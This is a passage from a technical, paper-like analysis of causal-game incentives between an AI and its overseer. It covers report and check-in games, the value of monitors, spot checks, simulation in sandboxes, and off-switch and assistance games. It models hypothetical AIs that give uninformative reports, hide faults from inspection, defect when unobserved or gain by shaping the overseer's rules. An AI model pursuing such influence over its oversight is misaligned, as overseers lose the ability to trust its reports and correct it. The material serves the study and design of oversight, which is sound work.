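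| Value of control over the overseer's decision | 0 | 0.3 |

At the truthful equilibrium, the AI gets a utility of 1. If we hid the task's safety from the AI while the overseer kept her rule, it could get 0.7 by always reporting "ok" or 0.3 by always reporting "warn", so the information is worth 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. Truthful reporting is the only policy that gets 1, so every optimal policy responds to safety. For the third row, suppose the task is unsafe and the AI warns. If the overseer had instead decided as she does after an "ok", she would have approved the task and the utility would have been 0 instead of 1.

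When the overseer always approves, the AI gets 0.7 whatever it knows or reports. It can report "ok" every time without loss, so it has no response incentive. It also has no instrumental control incentive, because no report changes her decision.

The last row shows the opposite pattern because value of control measures how much the AI would gain if it could also choose the rule that turns reports into decisions. At the truthful equilibrium, that rule is already perfect, so the AI would gain nothing. When the overseer always approves, the AI would gain 0.3 by replacing her rule with one that blocks after a warning. An instrumental control incentive means that the AI has influence that matters to its utility under the overseer's present rule, whereas a positive value of control means that it would gain from a different rule. In this game, the two agents could always get 1 if the AI chose both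 policies, so the value of control is 1 minus what they get at the equilibrium.

The two measures sometimes agree. In the equilibrium of the job market game where some workers study, a degree raises the chance of a job from 4/5 to 1, which gives the worker an instrumental control incentive on the hiring decision. The worker also has a value of control of 1 over that decision, because a guaranteed job without a degree would be worth 5 instead of 4.

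If the overseer could inspect the task herself, she would gain nothing at the truthful equilibrium, because she already learns what she needs from the report. At the other equilibrium she would gain 0.3. For the AI, information about safety is worth 0.3 at the truthful equilibrium and nothing at the other.

Both columns of the table have the same graph, probabilities and payoffs, so an analyst has to know what the overseer does with the reports to tell whether the instrumental control incentive is present. Measuring the payoffs more precisely wouldn't reveal this.

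### In some equilibrium or in every equilibrium

In the report game, the AI has a response incentive on safety at one equilibrium but not at another, so a statement about an incentive needs to specify which equilibria it covers. Two simple options are "in some equilibrium", meaning at least one equilibrium of the game, and "in every equilibrium", meaning all of them. Each of the four incentives in the table exists in some equilibrium of the report game but not in every one.

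Ruling out a harmful incentive requires showing that it exists in no equilibrium, while relying on a useful one requires showing that it exists in every equilibrium. These aims can conflict, as they do in the report game. There, the response incentive on safety is useful because it makes the AI's reports depend on the facts, but it exists only in the equilibria where the AI also has an instrumental control incentive on the overseer's decision. Excluding every equilibrium with that control incentive would leave only those where the overseer ignores the reports.

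With a response incentive, the claim contains a second quantifier. Written out, agent i has a response incentive on X in some equilibrium if

there is an equilibrium π such that every best response of agent i to π₋ᵢ responds to X.

This is stronger than saying that agent i's policy responds to X at some equilibrium. The difference matters when an agent is indifferent between policies.

Hammond and colleagues treat any question about a game, such as "what is the worker's expected utility?", as a formula in which the policy profile is a free variable. The question therefore has no definite answer until we say which profiles it covers. By default, they return the set of answers across all the rational outcomes. In the job market game, the rational outcomes are the Nash equilibria, so the answer is the set {5, 4, 3.5}. An analyst can also ask whether a statement holds for some or all of the outcomes,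 report only the highest and lowest values, or assign a probability to each policy profile.

Evidence can rule out some equilibria. If an analyst sees a worker at university, they can rule out the equilibria in which nobody studies, which leaves 3.5 and 4 as the possible values of the worker's expected utility. If the analyst instead learns that the worker's rule is to go to university whatever their temperament, only 3.5 remains. Seeing a single action usually rules out fewer equilibria than learning a complete decision rule.

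The same method works for incentives. In the report game, if the overseer blocks even one task, it cannot be using the always-approve rule, so the AI must have a response incentive on safety. No number of approvals can establish that the AI lacks this incentive, because the overseer also approves tasks at the truthful equilibrium. Ten approvals in a row have a probability of 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.03, at that equilibrium and are certain if the overseer always approves. To say which equilibrium is more likely, the analyst also needs prior probabilities for the two. If they began as equally likely, the truthful one would have a probability of just under 3% after the ten approvals.

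### Letting everyone adapt

The fixed-policy reading fits when the other agents don't notice a change or can't react to it. For the re-solved reading, we change the game, let every agent choose a policy for the new game, and compare the equilibria before and after. For example, to test the value of information, we would remove the AI's information link and solve the game again, with an overseer who knows that the AI can no longer see the fact.

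The difference between the readings is closely related to Hammond and colleagues' distinction between interventions made before and after agents choose their policies. The table applies this distinction to the job market game. In the second and third columns of results, the hiring system keeps the rule it had at the original equilibrium. In the last column, its designers know about the coin-toss lottery for university places and adapt the rule.

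| Original equilibrium | No change | Worker secretly forced to study | Secret lottery | Known lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody studies | 5 | −1.5 to 3.5 | 1.75 to 4.25 | 4.25 |
| Some study | 4 | 3.5 | 3.75 | 4.25 |
| Everybody studies | 3.5 | 3.5 | 1.75 to 3.25 | 4.25 |

Each entry is the worker's expected utility. Some entries are ranges because the hiring system can choose freely in off-path contexts. A known lottery gives 4.25 in every row because the hiring system replaces its earlier rule.

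The middle row shows that the two kinds of intervention can have opposite effects. Starting from the equilibrium where some workers study, a known lottery raises the worker's expected utility from 4 to 4.25, but a secret one lowers it to 3.75. Under the secret lottery, a worker who goes to university gets 3.5 on average and one who doesn't gets 4, because the system still rejects a fifth of non-graduates.

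Even the effect of the known lottery depends on the starting equilibrium. The lottery lowers the worker's payoff by 0.75 if nobody studied before, but raises it by 0.25 if some did and by 0.75 if everybody did. A re-solved comparison is between two sets of equilibria, so anyone who states its result as a single number has to say which equilibrium they assume from each set.

Under the fixed-policy reading, value of information lies between the two kinds of intervention. Only the agent that gains or loses the information can choose a new policy, as would happen if only that agent knew of the change. Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge's extension of causal games covers such cases.

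Whether information has any value can depend on which reading we choose. Suppose workers no longer know their own temperament. If the hiring system keeps its rule, they lose nothing at any of the three kinds of equilibrium, because each has a best response that ignores temperament, so the fixed-policy value of this information is always zero. If the system adapts, we have to solve the new game. A degree can't carry information about something the worker doesn't know, so the equilibrium where only some workers study disappears. The remaining equilibria are those where nobody studies, which give workers an expected utility of 5, and those where everybody does, which give them 3.5. For workers who began with an expected utility of 4, knowing their temperament was therefore worth either 4 − 5 = −1 or 4 − 3.5 = 0.5. The value can be negative because the hiring system adapts to what workers know.

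An AI can also influence its overseer under one reading and not the other. In the earlier equilibrium, the overseer always approves and the AI always reports "ok". If someone secretly replaces the AI's rule with truthful reporting, the overseer still approves everything and both still get 0.7. If the replacement is public, she learns that warnings are now accurate and starts to block after them, and both get 1. No individual report influences her decision at the original equilibrium, but the AI's reporting rule does if she knows it. A finding that the AI has no instrumental control incentive at this equilibrium therefore covers only its choice of report while her rule stays fixed. An AI that could credibly announce its reporting rule would gain by changing her behaviour.

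Hammond and colleagues make a re-solved comparison themselves, with figures from the UK home insurance market. The regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, had proposed banning insurers from charging new and existing customers different prices. They solve a game between two insurers and a customer with and without the ban. When they weight the equilibria equally, the share of customers who switch insurer falls from 36% without the ban to 21.6% with it.

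Averages of this kind depend on having the right list of equilibria, and this list is wrong. After the ban, the insurers in the model charge £288 and £250. It costs some of the first insurer's customers £38 to switch, so they are indifferent between staying and leaving. If they leave, the first insurer would earn more by charging £287 and keeping them. If they stay, the second would earn more by charging £249 and attracting them. Either way, one insurer gains by cutting its price by £1, so these prices are not an equilibrium.

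### Dependence without an incentive

At the job market equilibrium where some workers study, behaviour depends on temperament. Hard-working people go to university half the time, and lazy people never go. This dependence does not imply that the worker has a response incentive on temperament.

A hard-working person gets 4 with or without a degree, and a lazy person does better without one. Never studying is therefore a best response, and because that policy ignores temperament, there is no response incentive. At the other two kinds of equilibrium, workers make the same choice whatever their temperament. So the worker has no response incentive on temperament in any equilibrium, even though at one of them only hard-working people ever go to university.

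The worker has no reason to respond to temperament at this equilibrium, but the equilibrium exists only if they do. If hard-working people stopped going to university, half of all non-graduates would be hard-working, and the firm would do best to hire all non-graduates. The firm is willing to hire some non-graduates and reject others only if hard-working people go to university exactly half the time.

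The firm has no response incentive on education either. It treats graduates and non-graduates differently, but hiring everyone would give it the same expected utility of 1/2. If both sides ignored what they see, nobody would study and everyone would get a job, which is a different equilibrium.

The definition could be repaired by counting only the best responses that would form an equilibrium with the other agents' current policies. Given the hiring system's rule, the only such policy for the worker is the one in which hard-working people study half the time. This policy responds to temperament, so the repaired definition would give a response incentive at the mixed equilibrium. That matches the behaviour we would see, but it seems wrong to call it an incentive of the worker's, because a worker who ignored temperament would lose nothing. The extra condition comes from what keeps the hiring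 system's rule optimal, which an individual worker has no reason to care about.

It is clearer to keep the original definition and state separately whether the policy played at a given equilibrium responds to X. If it doesn't, there is no response incentive on X at that equilibrium, because the policy is itself optimal. But an AI with no response incentive on X may still play a policy that responds to X. An assurance that an AI's behaviour is independent of X at every equilibrium is therefore stronger than an assurance that the AI has no response incentive on X at any of them.

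The report game has the same problem. Suppose the overseer always approves, and the AI warns about every unsafe task and half of the safe ones. A task with a warning is then unsafe with probability 0.3/(0.3 + 0.35), or about 0.46. This is still below one half, so the overseer is right to approve it. The AI is indifferent about what it reports, so this is an equilibrium. The AI could stop making its reports depend on safety without losing anything, but an auditor who read the logs would see that dependence and might conclude that the AI is under some pressure to report accurately.

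### Randomised rules and counterfactuals

Value of information depends only on probabilities and payoffs, but response incentives also depend on counterfactuals. When decisions are random, we therefore need to know how the agent produces its random choices.

Suppose that the overseer always approves and the AI warns about half of the safe tasks and half of the unsafe ones. Under Hammond and colleagues' assumption of independent draws, the AI has one draw ready for safe tasks and another for unsafe ones. If someone makes a safe task unsafe, the AI uses the other draw and its report may change, so its policy counts as responding to safety. If the AI instead tosses a single coin and uses the result whether the task is safe or unsafe, making the task unsafe never changes the report, so the policy doesn't respond to safety. Both methods produce warnings at the same rates, so records of the AI's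 reports would not show which one it uses.

This ambiguity doesn't affect the response incentive itself when the agent whose incentive we are judging is the one randomising. If a randomised policy is optimal, every action it might take in a situation that can occur is optimal there, so fixing the result of its draw gives a deterministic policy that is also optimal. If the randomised policy doesn't respond to X, neither does the deterministic one. So we only need to check whether every deterministic optimal policy responds to X, which involves no draws by the agent.

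Whether an agent has an incentive at an equilibrium can depend on how other agents randomize. Imagine an overseer who sees whether a task comes from inside or outside the company and inspects half of the tasks from each source. The AI sees whether she is inspecting the current task, and its best action depends on whether she is. If she tosses a separate coin for each possible source of a task, changing the source could change whether she inspects the task, and so what the AI does. The AI then has a response incentive on the task's source. If she instead tosses one coin per task and ignores the source, changing the source never affects the AI's action, so the AI has no such incentive.

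Both versions have the same graph, payoffs and probabilities. Randomly assigning sources to tasks wouldn't distinguish them either, because she would inspect half of the tasks from each source in both versions. To find out which version is correct, an analyst would have to look at how she chooses tasks to inspect, for example whether she draws up the schedule before she knows where the tasks come from.

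## Value of information when the other side can adapt

When workers in the job market game stopped knowing their own temperament, their payoff could rise or fall, depending on which equilibrium followed. Information can also hurt an agent when the result doesn't depend on the choice of equilibrium, because there is a single equilibrium without the information and a single reasonable one with it.

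### Why a single decision-maker never loses

Suppose an agent must make a decision without seeing X, and its best policy gives an expected utility of v. If someone adds an information link from X to the decision, the agent can ignore X, follow its old policy and still get v. Its best policy with the link is therefore at least as good as the one without it.

In the early 1950s, David Blackwell extended this argument to noisy observations. One signal is a garbling of another if someone could produce it from the other by adding noise, without knowing the true state. An agent with the original signal could add the noise itself and act as it would have with the garbled one, so it can't be worse off. Blackwell also proved the converse, which implies that if neither signal is a garbling of the other, each is more useful for some decision.

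In a game, v is what the agent gets against the other agents' old policies. The agent can still ignore X, but this guarantees v only if the others keep those policies. If they know that the agent will see X, they will adapt their policies to how they expect it to use X, and it may be unable to convince them that it will ignore X.

The value of information is therefore never negative under the fixed-policy reading. It can be negative only under the re-solved reading.

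### The check-in game

Suppose an AI does either a small or a large part of a job before a scheduled check-in. At the check-in, the overseer either stops the job or lets it continue. The table gives the AI's payoff first and the overseer's second.

| | Overseer stops | Overseer continues |
|---|---|---|
| AI does a small part | 1, 3 | 4, 2 |
| AI does a large part | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |

The overseer would like the AI to do little of the job and then stop, but once it has done a large part, she would rather it finish.

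If the overseer can't see how much the AI has done, the AI gets 1 more by doing a small part, whatever she decides. She knows this, so she stops the job. This is the only equilibrium, and it gives the AI 1 and her 3.

If she can see the AI's progress, her best rule is to stop after a small part and continue after a large one. The AI then gets 1 for a small part and 3 for a large one, so it does a large part and she continues. Seeing the AI's progress therefore lowers her payoff from 3 to 1.

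Her fixed-policy value of information is 0 in both versions of the game because she already knows how much the AI does, which is a small part in the first version and a large part in the second. The observation hurts her because the AI knows how she will react to it.

She would do better if the AI believed that she would stop no matter what she saw. Small-stop is still a Nash equilibrium when she can see the AI's progress, because an AI that believes this threat never does a large part, so she never has to stop after one. Subgame perfection rules this equilibrium out because it requires policies to be optimal even in situations that never arise, and stopping after a large part would give her 0 instead of 1. The loss of 2 therefore assumes that the AI doesn't believe threats she would have no reason to carry out.

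These payoffs have the same order as those in a leader-follower game from the economist Kyle Bagwell. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) uses that game as one of its main examples. Bagwell found that the slightest noise in the follower's observation removes the leader's advantage if both players use deterministic policies. Suppose the overseer in the check-in game sees a progress report that is wrong 10% of the time. If the AI always did a large part, she would assume any report of a small part was an error and continue. The AI could then get 4 instead of 3 by switching to a small part, so large-continue is no longer an equilibrium.

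However, both sides randomise in some other equilibria, and one of these is almost as bad for the overseer. In this equilibrium, the AI does a large part 90% of the time. The overseer always continues when the report shows a large part, and continues with probability 0.58 when it shows a small one. A report of a small part is then equally likely to be right or wrong, so she is indifferent between stopping and continuing. Her expected utility is 1.1.

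The result is similar if the overseer sees nothing by default but can pay to look. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can pay to find out what another will do, for example by running an AI's code in a sandbox. The table applies that model to the check-in game and includes the noisy report for comparison. The second row assumes subgame perfection.

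| What the overseer can see | How often the AI does a large part | Overseer's expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Never | 3 |
| The AI's progress | Always | 1 |
| A report that is wrong 10% of the time | Never, 10% or 90% | 3, 2.7 or 1.1 |
| The AI's progress, if she pays 0.1 to look | Never, 10% or 90% | 3, 2.7 or 1.1 |

The last two rows each have three equilibria. In the worst one for an overseer who can pay to look, she looks a third of the time and otherwise lets the job continue. Given how often the AI does a large part, the information is worth exactly 0.1 to her, which is what it costs. Kovařík and colleagues prove that, in general, if a player looks some of the time but not always, the fixed-policy value of looking must equal its price.

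They also prove that an equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium after the option to look is added exactly when the price is at least the fixed-policy value of looking. In the check-in game, that value is 0 at small-stop, so small-stop remains an equilibrium at any price. An overseer who has to choose to look can therefore keep her payoff of 3, because she has no reason to look and the AI knows it. She can't keep that payoff if a dashboard always shows her the AI's progress.

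In other games, the option to look is worth much more than its fixed-policy value. In an example from Kovařík and colleagues, Alice has $100,000 and is considering letting an AI from a company called Bobble manage it. If the AI cooperates, Alice and Bobble gain $25,000 each. If it defects, Alice loses the $100,000 and Bobble gains $150,000. If Alice can't simulate the AI, she always declines, and neither gains anything.

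Suppose that for $7,000 Alice can simulate the AI and learn what it will do. In the new equilibrium, the AI defects 7% of the time, and Alice simulates it five times in six and otherwise trusts it blindly. She gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000. Under the fixed-policy reading, the defection rate stays at 7%, so a simulation saves her $7,000 on average, exactly its cost, and the option gives her no net benefit. But without the option she would lose her $16,250 gain, because the threat of simulation keeps the defection rate low. The model assumes that the AI cannot tell a simulation from the real interaction, or at least cannot react to the difference. Another equilibrium remains, in which the AI usually defects and Alice walks away without simulating it.

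### The matching game

Information given to the AI can also have a fixed-policy value of 0 and still change the outcome. Suppose a state has two equally likely values, and the AI chooses an act that matches the state or doesn't. The overseer approves or blocks without seeing the state or the act. The AI gets 1 if she approves and 0 if she blocks. She gets 1 for approving a match, −2 for approving a mismatch and 0 for blocking.

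Let m be the probability that the act matches the state. The overseer's expected utility from approving is m − 2(1 − m) = 3m − 2, so she is willing to approve only if m is at least 2/3. If the AI can't see the state, m is 1/2 whatever it does, so she always blocks and both get 0.

If the overseer knows that the AI can see the state, there is an equilibrium in which the AI always matches and she always approves, and both get 1. The AI has no reason to deviate, because she can't see the act and will approve whatever it does. The information makes approval possible but doesn't guarantee it, because there are also equilibria in which the AI matches too rarely and she blocks, so both still get 0.

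At each of these equilibria, the AI's fixed-policy value of seeing the state is 0. The graph has no directed path from the AI's act to its payoff, so once the overseer's rule is fixed, the act has no effect on the payoff. The AI gains only because the overseer knows that it is informed. If it learned the state in secret, she would keep blocking.

An indifferent AI may not choose the act that suits the overseer. Suppose using the state lowers the AI's payoff by a small amount k, perhaps because it takes computing time. If the overseer approves everything, the AI gets 1 − k by using the state and 1 by ignoring it, so it ignores the state. Matches then fall to one half and the overseer blocks. The equilibrium in which both get 1 therefore disappears for any k above 0.

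Spot checks can restore it. Suppose the overseer checks a random 10% of acts against the state before she decides, blocks any mismatches she finds, and lets the other 90% through unchecked. An AI that ignores the state mismatches half the time, so it loses 0.05 on average. The fixed-policy value of seeing the state is therefore 0.05, and the AI will use the state as long as k, the payoff it gives up to do so, is less than 0.05. In general, the overseer has to check a share of acts greater than twice k.

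### Marginal value along one equilibrium

Bertschinger and colleagues set out to define the value of information despite the two complications already seen in the job market game: which equilibria to compare, and how the other players react. They illustrate the players' reactions with the Cournot duopoly, in which two firms choose how much of the same product to make. Suppose production costs nothing and the price is 12 minus the firms' total output. If the firms choose simultaneously, each makes 4 units, the price is 4 and each earns 16. If the second firm sees the first firm's output before choosing, the first makes 6 units and the second's best response is to make 3. The price falls to 3, so the first firm earns 18 and the second earns 9, which is 7 less than it earned without seeing its rival's output.

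Bertschinger and colleagues consider only very small changes to the game, so that it is clear which equilibria to compare. They start from one equilibrium and follow it as the game's parameters change, tracing what they call a branch. If V is a player's expected utility along the branch and f is some measure of the amount of information in the game, the marginal value of information is the change in V divided by the change in f.

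In the noisy check-in game, the overseer has to know which equilibrium she is in to tell whether a more accurate progress report would help her. If the report is wrong with probability e, and e is less than 1/3, her expected utility is 3, 3 − 3e or 1 + e, depending on the equilibrium. Reducing the error rate by one percentage point therefore leaves her expected utility unchanged in the first equilibrium, raises it by 0.03 in the second and lowers it by 0.01 in the third. Bertschinger and colleagues see this dependence on the equilibrium as an advantage for regulators, who can observe how people currently behave and work out which small changes would help from there.

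Bertschinger and colleagues' main theorem concerns games with several adjustable parameters, such as a monitor's rates of false alarms and missed faults. The gradient of the player's expected utility V points in the direction in parameter space in which V rises fastest, and the gradient of the information f does the same for f. If neither gradient is zero, some small change to the parameters increases f but lowers V, unless the two gradients point in exactly the same direction. They rarely do when there are two or more parameters, so the paper concludes that almost every game has changes with negative marginal value of information.

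The theorem requires V and f to vary smoothly along the branch. To ensure this, the analysis mostly uses equilibria in which players sometimes make mistakes, but make a mistake less often the more it lowers their payoff. The theorem also requires that the parameters can change in any direction. If we only allow changes that add or remove noise in Blackwell's sense, the harmful directions may be ruled out.

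The result also applies to a single decision-maker, so it doesn't show that the harm comes from other players' reactions. Bertschinger and colleagues consider someone choosing between a safe action worth 0 and a risky one worth 1 in a good state and −2 in a bad state. The two states are equally likely. This could be an overseer who uses a monitor to decide whether to approve a task. The figures below assume she makes the best use of the monitor's results.

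| | Passes bad tasks | Fails good tasks | Information (bits) | Overseer's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor A | 17% | 22% | 0.289 | 0.22 |
| Monitor B | 5% | 40% | 0.281 | 0.25 |

Monitor A provides more information as measured by Shannon's mutual information, but the overseer does better with monitor B because B makes fewer of the errors that harm her most. This is consistent with Blackwell's theorem because neither monitor's output is a garbling of the other's. The overseer would do worse if she replaced B with A, though adding A's result to B's couldn't hurt her. So a vendor's claim that a new monitor is more informative overall doesn't show that it is better for a particular overseer.

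Information can also hurt every player at once. Bertschinger and colleagues prove that, at a given point on a branch, some small change gives players more information and makes all of them worse off if two conditions hold. First, some small change must make all of them worse off. Second, the gradient of f must not be a combination, with non-negative weights, of the gradients of the players' expected utilities. The researchers expect both conditions to hold in most games with more adjustable parameters than players. However, the first always fails in constant-sum games, where one player's loss is another's gain.

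In the leader-follower game with two separate error rates, both players could gain from a less informative channel at every point on the branch that is best for the leader. On the branch just below it, no change that reduced the channel's capacity helped both players.

One of their examples involves a large change, and the information is about the environment, not another player. Four thousand drivers choose between two routes to work, and the journey takes 65 minutes if they split evenly. A new road joins the two routes but is open only 10% of the time. If drivers don't know whether it is open, none of them tries it. If they all know, they all use it whenever it is open, and congestion lengthens the journey to 84 minutes. This raises the average journey time from 65 to 66.9 minutes. *Zero-Sum Games involving Teams against Teams* (2022) also includes an example, which is not a zero-sum game,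 in which all the decision-makers do worse when they know more about a random event that none of them can influence.

### When the other side's interests are opposed

In a zero-sum game, one side gains exactly what the other loses. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2020) shows that more information can't hurt a player in such a game. The paper builds on work by Marcin Pęski, who worked out exactly when one information structure is at least as good as another for a player in every finite zero-sum game.

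This is because a player's equilibrium payoff in these games equals the most it can guarantee itself whatever its opponent does. An extra observation gives the player more policies to choose from and takes none away, so this guarantee can't fall. The opponent's ability to adapt doesn't change this, because the guarantee already holds against the opponent's most damaging response.

For example, suppose an AI hides a fault in one of two modules and the overseer can inspect only one. She wants to find the fault, and the AI wants her to miss it. Without more information, she finds it half the time. If a log points to the right module 80% of the time, whichever module that is, she can find the fault that often by following the log. The AI can't reduce this by changing where it hides the fault, even if it knows about the log.

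A red-team exercise, in which one team tries to get an attack past another, meets this condition if the score depends only on whether the attack succeeds. Ordinary oversight usually doesn't meet it. The check-in game, for example, isn't zero-sum because both sides would rather finish a large job than abandon it. If inspections take up the overseer's time and the AI gains nothing from that loss, the game is no longer zero-sum and the theorem doesn't apply.

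Kovařík and colleagues also find that in zero-sum games, simulation benefits only the simulator. In other games, it can hurt both players, for example if the simulated player will cooperate only when it can keep something private. *Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information* (2020) gives an example in which one player can buy information about the other's move. As the information gets cheaper, the other player chooses a safe option more often to avoid exploitation. This leaves the buyer worse off, so the buyer would prefer to commit to ignoring the information. An overseer might have a similar problem if closer monitoring made an AI refuse useful but risky tasks.

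### When both sides want the same thing

More information is also safe, in a weaker sense, if the AI and the overseer have the same payoff. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) use a 2010 theorem by Ehud Lehrer, Dinah Rosenberg and Eran Shmaya to conclude that, in this case, giving either side more information never lowers the payoff from the best pair of policies. Both sides can still act as they would have with the old information, and since they have the same payoff, neither has a reason to exploit a change.

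This guarantee applies only to the best pair of policies. In the report game, the AI and the overseer also have identical payoffs, but at the equilibria where the overseer always approves, neither gains anything from the AI knowing whether a task is safe.

A higher payoff can also come with less deference to the human. In one of Garber and colleagues' examples, a human wants an AI to delete some files using code that may not work on her computer. She knows which version of the operating system she has, and the AI knows which type of code it has. The AI can run the code, ask her first or shut itself down. The table gives their common payoff if the code runs, and the payoff is 0 otherwise. All six combinations of version and code type are equally likely.

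| Operating system | Code type A | Code type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose she can see only the first digit of the version number. The best joint strategy is then for the AI always to ask and for her to approve only on version 2.0, which gives an expected payoff of 1. If she can see the full number, the AI should run type A code without asking and ask only about type B. She then knows that any request concerns type B and blocks it only on version 1.0, where it would crash her computer. The expected payoff rises to 4/3, whereas they could get only 7/6 if the AI still always asked. Giving the human more information therefore makes the AI ask half as often. An overseer who values deference for its own sake, perhaps because she doubts that the AI is acting in her interests, could reasonably see this as a loss.

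The human must also consider what she can infer from the AI's behaviour. Garber and colleagues prove that if she ignores the AI's choice to ask, more information can lower the payoff. For example, suppose type A code is worth 4 on versions 1.0 and 1.1, while type B is worth 0 on 1.0 and −6 on 1.1. Both are worth −10 on 2.0. The AI asks when it has type A code and shuts itself down when it has type B. If she sees only the first digit of the version, she approves the code on both 1.0 and 1.1, because it is worth 0.5 on average across those versions and both types. The expected payoff is 4/3. If she sees that the version is 1.1, she blocks the code, because the average across both types is −1. This is a mistake because the AI never asks about type B code, and the expected payoff falls to 2/3.

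In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) study a broader class of games with a common payoff, in which the AI can affect what the human sees. They find that the best policies sometimes require the AI to hide things from her. In one example, she is choosing a version of a software package from a list, and only the AI knows which versions are compatible with her other software. If it can't tell her directly, it should remove the incompatible versions from the list. If she knows the AI's policy, she learns more about what will work from the shorter list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always a best pair of policies in which the AI's policy as a whole does not withhold information from a human who knows that policy, even if some of its individual actions would do so in isolation.

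This result requires the human to play optimally. Emmons and colleagues also consider a human who makes more mistakes when her options are close in value. She chooses between two settings. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A short summary tells her which is better, and a full manual also tells her by how much. With the summary, she compares 0 with an average of 4 and rarely makes a mistake. With the manual, she sometimes learns that the difference is only 1, and then she often chooses wrongly. At the level of error they consider, her expected utility is about 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual. Blackwell's argument assumes that she can ignore the extra detail, but she can't, so the argument doesn't apply here.

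### When interests partly overlap

Most oversight lies between these two cases, since the AI and the overseer agree about some outcomes and disagree about others. Emmons and colleagues cite a 2003 paper by Bruno Bassan and co-authors, which identified a class of games where more information improves the Nash equilibria for all players. The class includes games with a common payoff, as well as some others. But the players in these games move only once and at the same time, so the result doesn't cover an overseer who acts after seeing what the AI has done.

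More information can also hurt an overseer who relies on an AI's reports. *In Simple Communication Games, When Does Ex Ante Fact-Finding Benefit the Receiver?* (2020) proves that investigating a question before hearing from an informed sender can leave the receiver worse off in some games with at least three states, three actions and two messages. An overseer who does her own research first may therefore lose more from changes in the AI's reports than she gains from the research.

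Where no such theorem applies, an overseer can still protect herself by keeping a new observation secret. For example, if the AI doesn't know about a new monitor and can't detect it, its policy stays the same. The fixed-policy reading then applies, so the monitor can't hurt an overseer who uses it well. This protection ends when the AI learns about the monitor or its developers retrain it on data that reflects the monitor's effects.

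She can also announce a binding rule, before the AI acts, for how she will use an observation. She can always choose a rule that ignores the observation, so she can do at least as well as if she committed without it, assuming the AI makes the same choice in both cases when it is indifferent. In the check-in game, if she binds herself to stop the job whatever she sees, the AI's best choice is a small part, and her payoff returns to 3. This works only if the AI knows about the rule and believes she will stop a large job, even though she would prefer to let it continue once it is under way.

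## Response and control incentives between an AI and its overseer

In the check-in game, an overseer who commits in advance to stopping the job changes how much of it the AI does, even though the AI acts first. The AI is responding to the rule she will follow, since she hasn't made her decision yet. Claims about whether an AI responds to its overseer, or influences her, can be about either decisions or rules, and evidence about one is often not evidence about the other.

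### Responses to observations and responses to rules

A response incentive concerns how a decision varies with what the agent observes while everyone's decision rules stay the same. For example, at the truthful equilibrium of the report game, if someone replaces a warning with an "ok" before it reaches the overseer, she approves a task she would otherwise have blocked.

One agent's decision rule responds to another's if changing the second agent's rule changes which rules are best for the first. Suppose an AI can test its code before submitting it. Testing lowers its payoff by 1, and skipping the tests lowers it by 5 if the overseer audits that job. She commits to auditing a random fraction of jobs, and the AI knows the fraction. At 10%, skipping lowers the AI's payoff by 0.5 on average, so the AI never tests. At 30%, the average loss is 1.5, so it always tests. The AI doesn't know in advance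 which jobs she will audit, so an extra audit of one particular job can't change whether the AI tested it.

The ordinary diagram of this game has no directed path from the audit to the AI's decision, so the AI has no response incentive on the audit. Auditing still influences the AI, but this influence appears only in the mechanised graph, as an arrow from the overseer's rule to the AI's rule.

Even with this arrow, some changes to her rule don't affect the AI's. If she raises the audit rate from 10% to 15%, the AI still does better by skipping the tests. Hammond and colleagues allow for this in one of their methods for answering counterfactual questions, which keeps as much of the agents' actual behaviour as possible. They sort the decision rules into groups whose members depend on one another, take the groups in order, and work out which rules would be rational for each group before and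 after the change. If the rational rules are the same in both cases, the group keeps its actual rules. Under this method, the AI keeps its rule if the audit rate rises to 15%, but not if it rises to 30%.

### Instructions and reports

In a reversed version of the report game, the overseer has the information and the AI needs it. A running job should stop with probability 0.3. The overseer knows whether it should, and she tells the AI either "stop" or "carry on". The AI sees only her instruction, then halts the job or continues it. Both get 1 if the AI does the right thing and 0 otherwise. The arithmetic is the same as in the report game. In one equilibrium, her instructions are accurate and the AI follows them, so both get 1. In another, the AI continues the job whatever she tells it, and both get 0.7 on average.

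When the overseer's instructions are accurate, the AI has a response incentive on them, since only an obedient policy gets a payoff of 1. The overseer also has an instrumental control incentive on the AI's decision. When the AI ignores her instructions, neither incentive exists. The AI ignores them because they carry too little information to be worth following, not out of defiance, and she has no reason to improve them because the AI ignores them.

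Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, gives commands as an example of something a safe AI should respond to. The thesis also models safe shutdown using "shutdown games", in which an AI is guaranteed not to harm its overseer if it is obedient and cautious and she is vigilant. Obedience alone isn't enough, because an AI could follow every shutdown instruction and still influence whether she gives one. Such an AI might have both a response incentive and an instrumental control incentive on the instruction.

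The AI can have an instrumental control incentive on the overseer's decision only if her decision rule responds to what the AI does. She doesn't need a response incentive, and her rule may respond only in a situation that never arises.

### An AI that gains from approval

Suppose we change the report game so that the AI gets a payoff of 1 when the overseer approves a task and 0 when she blocks it. Her payoffs stay the same, and 30% of tasks are still unsafe.

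She now approves every task in every equilibrium. If one report were less likely than the other to lead to a block, the AI would always send that report. The report would then give her no information, and she would approve because 70% of tasks are safe. If both reports were equally likely to lead to a block, the task would still be more likely safe than not after at least one of them. She would approve after that report, and so she would also approve after the other.

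In two of these equilibria, the AI always reports "ok" and the overseer approves. They differ only in how she would respond to a warning. A permissive overseer would still approve, while a wary one would block.

| | Permissive overseer | Wary overseer |
|---|---|---|
| AI's reports | Always "ok" | Always "ok" |
| Overseer's decisions | Always approves | Always approves |
| Expected utility (AI, overseer) | 1, 0.7 | 1, 0.7 |
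| AI's utility if it sent a warning | 1 | 0 |
| AI's instrumental control incentive on her decision | No | Yes |

The wary overseer has no response incentive on the report, because the AI never warns and she would do just as well by always approving. The AI's control incentive therefore depends on how she would respond to a warning, a part of her rule that she never uses and could change without loss.

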